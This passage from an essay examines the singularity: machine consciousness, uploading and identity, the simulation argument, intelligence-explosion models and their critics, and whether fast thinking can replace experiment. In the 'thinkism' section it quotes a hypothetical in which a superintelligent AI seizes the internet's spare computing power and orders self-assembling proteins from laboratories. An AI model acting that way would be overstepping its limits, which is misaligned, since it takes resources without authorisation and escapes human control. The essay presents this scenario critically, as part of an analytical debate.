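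Seth's own theory is that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and chemistry, to keep it within the limits of survival, and that the most basic experiences come from these predictions. Because a language model has no body to keep alive, Seth thinks AI on its present course is unlikely to become conscious, though machines that were more like brains or living things might.

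His theory gives Searle's "causal powers" some content, which Searle never did. But the evidence for it is limited. Every conscious creature we know of is alive, but each also evolved, is made of cells, and has a nervous system that processes information, so we can't tell from these creatures which of those features matters. A defender of Chalmers could also say that a chip doesn't need to clear waste, as long as it fires when the neuron would have.

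Asking machines whether they are conscious won't help, since Searle noted in 1999 that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they would produce fluent descriptions of experience whether they had any or not. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead compared how AI systems work with what consciousness requires according to several scientific theories. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. However, they assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so their result won't persuade anyone who agrees with Searle or Seth.

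### The person in the scanner

Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. At the Partisan Review symposium, Kurzweil imagined his own upload recalling his childhood in Queens, his companies and his walk into the scanner, and then announcing that the technology worked.

This relies on the pattern view of identity, which Moravec had set out in *Mind Children*. On this view, a person is a pattern of memories and dispositions, not the matter that carries it. A person survives the replacement of most of their body's atoms over the years, so they should also survive a change from cells to silicon.

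The obvious difficulty is that a pattern can have many copies. Searle jokingly asked who would own his house and who would be married to his spouse if he made a million copies of himself. The logical problem is that if the original is identical to both copy A and copy B, then A and B must be identical to each other. But A might be in Boston while B is in Tokyo, so they can't be one person. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot raises this objection in *Software Immortals* (2012) and argues that Kurzweil and Moravec face the same puzzle as believers in bodily resurrection.

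They could add a rule that a person survives only if there is exactly one copy. But then Ada, who has just woken up in a computer, would stop being Ada if a technician in another building made a second copy. It is strange that her survival should depend on something that doesn't affect her. The problem is just as serious when the scan leaves the original alive. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil admits that he would object if somebody made a copy of him and then proposed to get rid of his old body.

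Gradual replacement avoids some of these problems. In Chalmers's version, the brain goes from wholly biological to 99 per cent biological, then 98, and so on, so a working mind is present throughout and there is never a finished copy beside the original. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that uploading would make a person jump from one place to another without passing through the points between, which objects don't do. Chalmers replied that a university can jump this way by decree, and that in gradual uploading the move happens one neuron at a time.

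He doubts that there is a deep fact about survival. If there isn't, the remaining question is what people care about, and anyone who came to care about their future upload as they now care about their future self would have no further reason to refuse uploading. This view is consistent, but it falls far short of Kurzweil's promise, because someone who pays for a scan out of fear of dying wants more than the possibility of learning not to mind.

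### Whether physics forbids the copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that the brain scan itself may be impossible. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he asks whether quantum mechanics limits how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a brain without destroying it. The no-cloning theorem is relevant because it shows that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

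The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies the state |0⟩ to give |0⟩|0⟩, and copies |1⟩ to give |1⟩|1⟩. A quantum system can also be in a mixture, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum processes act on each part of a mixture separately, so the machine turns it into

a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

Two genuine copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

These are equal only if a or b is zero, which means that there was no mixture to begin with.

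The theorem matters to uploading only if tiny quantum details affect what a person does, for instance by influencing whether a neuron fires. Aaronson says that whether they do is an unsolved scientific question. He is sceptical of his own proposal and accepts that it would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators. The proposal is also an objection only to copying a particular brain, not to building some brain-like machine that passes the Turing test.

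If he were right, he could also answer Searle's point about a million copies. Physicists can transfer a quantum state only by destroying the original, so a person might be moved this way but could never be duplicated. It is less clear that the quantum details missing from a copy matter to identity. If a quantum accident had made one of your neurons fire a moment later this morning, you might have chosen tea instead of coffee, but you would still have been the same person.

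### Whether we are already simulated

Anyone who accepts that a simulated person would be conscious has to face the possibility of being one. Bostrom's argument, from *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), is that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that survive choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one. If f is the fraction of civilisations that run such simulations, N is the average number that each of these runs, and each simulation contains about as many people as the real history did, then the fraction of all people who are simulated is

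fN / (fN + 1)

If only one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, but each of those runs a million, there are 1,000 simulations for every civilisation and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. Bostrom doesn't conclude that we are simulated, because the fraction of civilisations that run simulations could be close to zero. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability at around 20 per cent.

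Winfield gives three reasons for believing that the universe is real. The first is Occam's razor, since a vast simulation is an extremely complicated explanation of what we see. But Bostrom infers the simulation from assumptions about what future civilisations will do, rather than proposing it to explain what we see, so a critic has to attack those assumptions.

Winfield's second reason comes from his work as a roboticist. Robots that perform well in simulation often fail in the real world, because every simulation is an approximation, and each further 1 per cent of accuracy takes more resources than the last. Yet the closer scientists look at the universe, the more detail they find, and Voyager 1 left the solar system without reaching the edge of a simulation. This is good evidence against a simulation built with few resources, but weaker evidence against one with more resources that fills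 in details only where somebody looks. The robots also fail because they move from simulation to reality. People inside a simulation would never make that move, so they would have no reality to compare the simulation with.

His third reason is his conjecture that a simulation always uses more energy than the real thing, so nobody could simulate a whole universe from inside it. But the conjecture fails for simulations that leave things out, and Bostrom's simulators would leave out nearly everything except brains and what those brains observe. Bostrom estimated that all the mental activity in human history amounts to at most 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might do 10⁴² operations per second, so it would need about a millionth of a second to simulate all of that activity.

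Others reject the argument because they doubt that simulated brains would feel anything. This is partly why Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doesn't take the idea seriously. Chalmers answers that this view is also speculative. Even if Godfrey-Smith gave only a 10 per cent chance that conscious simulated people are possible, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody would make a great many of them, there would be a 1 per cent chance that most people are simulated. This calculation treats the two chances as independent, but Chalmers needs only a result too large to ignore.

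The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Bostrom's argument against Chalmers, who had defended the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2013) argued that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already have happened and we would be doomed. As Chalmers described the argument, superintelligent beings would create so many simulated people that we are probably among them, and would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, millions at a time, just as scientists now leave programs running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. He added that simulators who took precautions against leaks would have little to fear from their simulations.

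Neither man can know what such beings would want, so their predictions of doom are guesswork. Prinz's first step is harder for a Singularitarian to avoid. Anyone who expects superintelligence and conscious uploads has already accepted most of what Bostrom's argument requires. Someone who agrees with Seth can reject the argument, because if simulated people feel nothing, a person who feels a toothache isn't one of them. The exception is a real brain connected to a simulated world. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, argue that on some theories of consciousness this may be the only way to live in a simulation.

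## Whether intelligence can multiply itself

An intelligence explosion doesn't need conscious machines, but it does need each generation of machines to be better than the last at building the next one. Good asserted in a few lines that they would be. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers set the reasoning out in separate premises, so that critics can say which one they deny. He uses three labels:

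- **AI** is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
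4. So there will be AI++, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve the methods that produce software. But some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Getting better at ordinary reproduction doesn't make babies smarter, and copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy smarter. A brain emulation would therefore be AI without leading directly to AI+, though Chalmers expects emulations to help find a method that does.

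The explosion is in the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker. Suppose also that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. The first AI+ can then build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor can do the same, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Chalmers calls the second supposition the "proportionality thesis". He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the best one to attack. (Few people took the hint. In 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on the paper in a special journal issue had concentrated on it.)

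### Whether intelligence has a size

It makes sense to multiply intelligence by 1.1 only if intelligence is a quantity. Kelly denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog. He lists five assumptions behind the belief in superhuman AI, and says that none of them has any evidence behind it:

1. AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.
2. Engineers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
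3. They can make human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly thinks intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from dimmest to brightest. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but not at everything. He offers the industrial revolution as a precedent. After two hundred years of machinery, some machine can beat a person at any given physical task, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

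He also argues that an engineer can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. This is true when resources are fixed. With more resources, a general system can outperform earlier specialised ones at their own tasks, and it can also use specialised programs when it needs them, as people use calculators.

Kelly questions the fourth assumption by observing that everything physical seems to be finite and asking why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit so recently. Kelly may well be right that a limit exists, but it could be just above Einstein's intelligence or a million times higher.

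When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that it improves by levels. Each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly pointed out that this is nearly the opposite of an explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while the result improves one level at a time. But Kelly's claim that there was "zero evidence" of exponential improvement in AI's performance, on any measure, is out of date, because METR's time horizon has been doubling for years.

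François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He also argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain wouldn't achieve much on its own.

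Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply uses a coin that may be biased. One program always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another uses a rule of Laplace's, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a chance of

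(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about 67 per cent for heads. The first program does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. If the figure is 7 per cent, the first program predicts very badly, while Laplace's rule soon gets close to the right figure. A person is more general still, because she would notice if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. None of these methods would work in a universe without patterns, but ours has them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one mind being more general than another in our world.

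Chollet also pointed to children who grow up without human company and never learn to speak. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that evolution could rely on children having people around them, not that a mind must get its abilities from a culture. His best example is AlphaGo, which began by studying many human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play far better than any human, without using any human games. That is strong evidence about Go, where a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won, but weaker evidence about chemistry or politics.

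Chollet argues, in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2018), that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. This is true, but no single brain has designed an airliner either. Chollet would reply that civilisation designed airliners, which is his point. However, his argument counts more against a single isolated intelligence than against many working together, and a company that owned one human-level program could run thousands of copies, give them the contents of every library and let them divide the work.

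### Faster and smarter

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put forward in 1985. Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. If human-level programs do the engineering, their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling long before then. But if each round also made the machines 10 per cent more intelligent, fifty rounds would still take less than four years.

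Hutter (2012), a computer scientist, argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up a simulated person and their simulated world by the same factor would make no difference the person could notice. Speeding up only the person would give them more time to think about each thing they see, but less new information per hour of thinking. Speeding up only the world would have the reverse effect. Hutter expects either change to help up to a point, but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information by thinking about it.

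There may also be a limit to intelligence itself. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and in a world containing only that game, nobody could behave more intelligently. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer can work it out in full, so programs can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter helped to devise a formal measure of intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1, which at face value rules out an intelligence explosion.

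He then shows how easy it is to make it explode on paper. Suppose a chess program's score rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1 after a year. If I is the score, now report 1/(1 − I) instead:

| Score | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed score | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite |

The transformed score becomes infinite after a year, though the program is the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he can't rule out that tiny differences near the top would matter enormously in the real world. He also can't rule out that people are already near the top, though he doubts it.

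METR's time horizon has the same weakness. A machine that could do tasks of any length as reliably as short ones would have an infinite horizon, but it wouldn't be infinitely intelligent. IQ scores are no better. Eden, who takes the singularity seriously, accepts in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that they would become meaningless for minds far above ours. For the dispute to be about facts, the two sides need a measure with natural units, such as how much computing a program needs for a given job.

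### A machine that is only good at research

Chalmers has an answer to Kelly that doesn't require intelligence to be one thing. The explosion needs only some ability, G, that helps to create systems with more of it. His example is programming. If people can write a program that programs slightly better than they do, and each such program can write one that is better by at least the same factor, then programming ability explodes, whether or not other abilities improve.

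The explosion would matter to most people only if it also increased other abilities. Chalmers sums up the requirements as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". An ability must amplify itself, it must go together with abilities people care about, and the process must continue without anyone stopping it. The second requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because an AI that excels at programming need not be good at protein science if it can write another program that is.

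This reply answers Kelly's first two counter-claims, because a mind with uneven abilities can still improve its successor. A critic of the intelligence explosion now has to show that, in AI research specifically, better researchers would not produce proportionately better researchers. Kelly touches on this when he says that inventing new kinds of mind takes experiments and data as well as thought.

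### The growth equation

A simple equation describes the possibilities:

dI/dt = k I^r

Here I is the machines' ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant that sets the initial speed, and r describes how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, ability grows by the same amount each year, however capable the machines become. If r is 1, it grows by the same percentage. The table starts from an ability of 1 and an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year:

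| r | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | Infinite | |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | | |

If r is below 1, growth continues for ever but its percentage rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, ability becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)k) years; in practice, growth continues until something outside the equation stops it. An r above 1 doesn't have to mean a sudden explosion. At 1.1, ability takes a century to become infinite, and an r of 1 with a larger k would produce faster growth for most of that time. In the first column, which shows ability after five years, all rows but the last are within about 15 per cent of one another, so an observer could easily live through the start of an explosion without being able to tell.

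Chalmers's steady gains of 10 per cent a round correspond to r = 1, if every round takes the same time. After 50 rounds they multiply ability by about 117. He also describes how the proportionality thesis could fail, with a gain of 10 per cent in the first round, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third and so on. The product

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

never gets past about 1.21, however many rounds there are. This is much worse for the Singularitarian than an r slightly below 1, because here progress has a ceiling and there it only slows down.

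### Walsh's list

The computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people but doubts that progress will then run away. He gave six reasons in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016). Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to all six, even though he had published nearly the same objections himself the year before Walsh:

| Walsh's objection | Yampolskiy's reply |
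|---|---|
| Speed alone doesn't raise intelligence | Nobody knows what a dog could learn in thousands of years |
| Human-level intelligence is nothing special | It is special, because people can in principle carry out any computation |
| Doing a task well is different from improving your ability to do it | A machine better than people at everything would be better at AI research too |
| The easy improvements come first | Shrinking gains can still add up without limit |
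| Physics limits intelligence | The limits may be too far away to matter |
| No computer can solve some problems | A superintelligence doesn't have to solve them |

The last two replies are good enough. Yampolskiy himself thinks the third objection is the strongest, and AlphaGo Zero shows why, since it plays Go better than any human but cannot design a better Go program. His reply is true of a superintelligence by definition. But the question is how machines become superintelligent, and a machine could match people at most jobs long before it was any good at AI research.

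In his fourth reply, Yampolskiy cites the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking although the total grows without limit. The mathematics is correct, but such growth can be very slow. Suppose each round of improvement adds 10 per cent divided by the number of the round, so the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5. Ability has no ceiling, but after 50 rounds it has grown only about 1.56-fold. It takes some 620 rounds to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. Yampolskiy also says that later discoveries might matter more than earlier ones, in which case the gains wouldn't shrink. That would restore the case for an intelligence explosion, but he offers it only as a possibility.

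### The fish pond

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most thorough case for shrinking gains. He grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the claimed growth in intelligence. He says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that Chalmers offers very little. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

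Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, and that it isn't obvious Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms are fair, and one early success can't show that gains will stay proportionate for fifty rounds.

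Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. More capable researchers don't replenish the easy discoveries, so he expects machines to meet the same difficulty as people.

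He uses the same idea against Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a model of explosive growth. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a machine by the machine's "recalcitrance", which means how hard it is to improve:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. The machine's own effort then gives r = 2. With some outside help at the start, its intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite in eighteen. He justifies this case with Moore's law, supposing that computers doubled in capacity every eighteen months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant.

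Thorstad answers that the effort didn't stay constant, and points to the eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and his co-authors found. Bostrom did make a real mistake here, but correcting it changes less than Thorstad suggests. Let each doubling of ability make the next doubling 2^b times as much work, and let it multiply the machines' research output by 2^a. Then

r = 1 + a − b

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more work than the one before, and b is about 0.2. Bostrom had in effect assumed that b is 0 and a is 1, which gives r = 2. Correcting b lowers r to 1.8, which still produces an explosion. Chips got harder to improve, but their power grew much faster than the difficulty, so researchers whose productivity grew in step with that power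 would easily have kept up.

Whether an explosion happens then depends on a, and here Thorstad has a more serious objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Given the chip figures, an explosion requires a to be more than 0.2, so 33 million times the transistors would have to make machines at least 32 times as productive in research. That is far less than a proportional increase, but computers did no independent research for most of those fifty years, so the period doesn't show whether they can achieve it.

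Thorstad supports his view with a study by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. Chess and Go are poor examples because their rating scale, Elo, is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad reads the results in the way least favourable to an intelligence explosion, but an enthusiast who measured progress by the odds would make the opposite mistake.

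Chips may also be an unusually favorable case. Bloom and his co-authors put b at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With that value, even machines whose output doubled with every doubling of ability would have an r of −1, and progress would become very slow. Whether AI research is more like chip-making or more like the whole economy is therefore one of the main open questions.

### The slowest part

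Shrinking gains aren't the only way for a feedback loop to fail. In the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet says that self-improvement is real but usually doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Thorstad takes a similar point from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly and the remaining tenth takes as long as ever, the whole job gets only ten times faster. In general, if p is the share that machines do in no time at all,

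greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

| Share done instantly | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The table also shows how quickly the pace could rise as automation nears completion. Going from nothing to 50 per cent merely doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. A critic who saw little acceleration in the first half of the process would be right about the past but might be badly wrong about the next few years. Whether the last few per cent can be automated depends on what they consist of, since it is easier to automate writing code than to eliminate the wait for a new chip factory.

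### AI doing AI research in 2026

The first half of the process may now be under way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The increase is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that models lead does not show how fast the work is progressing.

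Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The two results are compatible because, by the formula above, machines that do 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work can't make the whole more than 1.35 times as fast, even if they need no time at all. (They could add more by doing research that nobody would otherwise have done.) A doubling would be surprising until their share was around half.

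In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks, even as their scores on other tests rose. This supports Walsh's distinction between being good at tasks and being good at self-improvement. It doesn't show that r is below 1, since the early years of an explosion would look much like ordinary growth.

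A paper published the same month takes the possibility much more seriously. Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. If it did, p would be much higher than it is now. But such an extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue, so it can't be evidence that the feedback will be strong enough to sustain it.

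In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported even bolder forecasts from experts, who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Experts changing their minds is a reason to pay attention, but r depends on what happens in the laboratories, and so far nobody outside them can measure it.

### How to measure r

The simplest method is to time successive doublings. If the equation is right, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Efficiency suits this method because it has a natural unit. A program that needs half as much computing for the same job has doubled its efficiency, and its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

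| Time for three successive doublings | r |
|---|---|
| 8, 10 and 12.5 months | 0.7 |
| 8, 8 and 8 months | 1 |
| 8, 6 and 4.5 months | 1.4 |

This works only if the laboratory's staff and computing budget stay the same, and in recent years they have grown enormously. A company that doubled its budget every year could see its doubling times get shorter even if its machines did no research. Somebody who put those times into the table would mistake the effect of higher spending for an intelligence explosion.

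A controlled experiment would avoid this. A laboratory could give two similar teams the same number of people and chips, let one use the current AI system and the other a version twice as efficient, and see how long each takes to reach the same goal. The difference in time gives a. The laboratory could then measure b by asking the first team to achieve the next doubling with the same tools and seeing how much longer it takes.

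Suppose each doubling takes 15 per cent more work than the last, roughly as with chips. Then r is about 1.06 if the better system speeds the team up by 20 per cent, but about 0.94 if the speed-up is only 10 per cent. The difference between an eventual explosion and a gradual slowdown could therefore be smaller than the normal variation between two research teams, so the laboratory would need many pairs of teams to detect it. It would also have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of systems, because r could start above 1 and fall below it once the easy improvements are gone.

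## Whether fast thinking can replace experiment

Machines that are brilliant at research may still have to wait for experimental results. Kelly calls the contrary belief "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asks what happens the next day. His own answer is "not much", but he also quotes a Singularitarian answer. In that scenario, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tool for building more advanced machines.

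He accepts that such an AI is possible and would speed up science, but he objects that the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking hard, because it doesn't contain the necessary facts. Finding them takes experiments on living things, which need days, months or years to respond. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

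The protein step in the scenario has proved a good test, and both sides can cite the result. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins by computation, but it was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly fifty years. Nobody has comparable data on what slows ageing in people.

### What a simulation can replace

Vinge's answer was that fast minds would run most of their trials in simulation. A commenter on Kelly's essay similarly argued that when scientists have a good enough model of something, experimenting on the model *is* the thinking. This sometimes works. The United States has not set off a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulations to check that its weapons would still work. But it can check those simulations against data from the more than one thousand tests it had already carried out. Kelly replies that somebody has to test every model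 against the thing it represents, at the speed of that thing. If a model predicts that a drug will add ten years to people's lives, checking the prediction takes a long time.

Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. Winfield says it is especially troublesome when engineers evolve robots in simulation. Selection favors whatever scores well, including designs that rely on the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor has slightly too much grip, the winning robot may depend on that grip and fall over in the laboratory.

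Faster thinking can make a simulator's errors more harmful, because a more thorough search is more likely to pick out designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose its estimates are off by about 10 per cent, at random, and all the designs are in fact equally good. The best-looking of ten designs will appear about 15 per cent better than it is, and the best-looking of a million will appear nearly 50 per cent better.

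Simulators get steadily more expensive as they become more accurate, and Winfield suspects that perfect accuracy would cost an infinite amount. He compares this to hi-fi, where perfectly reproducing the sound of a Stradivarius ends up costing more than hiring a real one and a violinist to play it. In a weather model, for example, halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points. The model usually has to take time steps half as long too, so it needs about 16 times as much computing. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, one such improvement becomes affordable about every five years.

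An easier remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, varying friction, the size of the cube and other properties so that its training wouldn't depend on particular values. The real hand could then solve the cube, though it succeeded only about one time in five on the hardest scrambles. Simulation replaced nearly all the practice, but OpenAI still had to test the real hand to find out how well the training had worked.

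### The three-week boat

George Hotz, an engineer known online as geohot, makes a similar argument from manufacturing in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). He believed in runaway self-improvement before his company, Comma, began selling a device about as complex as a mobile phone and he learned how many things go wrong. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails at random after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. He also asks whether anyone considered barnacles on the ocean data centre pictured in the forecast he is criticising.

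Hotz says that such problems are manageable, but that human speed generally isn't what limits the work. Shipping by boat from China takes three weeks, however intelligent the customer is. Making a chip takes three months, with little human involvement.

Some of his examples are weaker than they look, because a better planner would order the part earlier or notice that it was wrong before it shipped. The three months that each factory run takes may not matter much either. If a chip takes eighteen months to design and needs two runs, the whole project takes two years. Instant design would cut that to six months, a quarter of the time. The delay is more serious for anyone who needs a new factory, which takes years to build.

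### How much time thought can save

The same arithmetic works for any project. Let *s* be the share of the time that goes on thinking, and let *k* be how many times faster the new thinker is. A project that used to take ten years then takes

10 × (1 − s + s/k) years

| Share spent thinking | Ten times faster | A thousand times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.003 years | 7 years |
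| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.005 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.009 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.11 years | 0.1 years |

Whatever share of research time is spent thinking, thinking ten times faster saves nine-tenths of the time that faster thinking could save. Vinge's minds, which run a million times faster than ours, would therefore gain little over minds that run ten times faster, unless almost all of the work is thought. Kurzweil's scientists make a century's progress in an hour. A century has about 880,000 hours, so experiments could make up no more than about a millionth of the century's work.

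Faster design would have done little to speed up Moderna's covid vaccine. The company settled on the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation.

Kelly and the Singularitarians are therefore disagreeing mostly about *s*, and there is no single answer, because it differs from field to field.

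### Fewer and better experiments

The table's assumption that a smarter researcher would run the same experiments as before, one after another, is unfair to the Singularitarian. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes controls some trait in mice, a biologist can switch off any set of genes at once, and the mice take three months to show the effect.

| Method | Rounds of experiment | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
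| Switch off one gene at a time | 999 | 250 years |
| Switch off half of the remaining candidates each time | 10 | 2.5 years |
| Test ten overlapping sets at once | 1 | 3 months |

In the last method, she numbers the genes in binary, which takes ten digits, and uses ten groups of mice, one for each digit. In each group she switches off every gene whose number has a 1 in that digit's place. The trait changes only in the groups where the responsible gene is switched off, so the results give her that gene's number. This method takes no more experiments than halving, and she can run them all at the same time.

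This example is simplified, since most traits depend on many genes and a mouse with 500 genes switched off would be dead. But it shows how intelligence can save time that is listed in the table as waiting. The saving is limited, because no choice of experiment can get an answer from these mice in less than three months. To get one sooner, the biologist needs a better instrument, such as a blood test that reveals the effect after a day.

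### What Amodei concedes

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of Kelly's argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think even these would transform the world in days, because cells and animals run at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people, their laws and the laws of physics impose delays. Like Kelly, he doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator.

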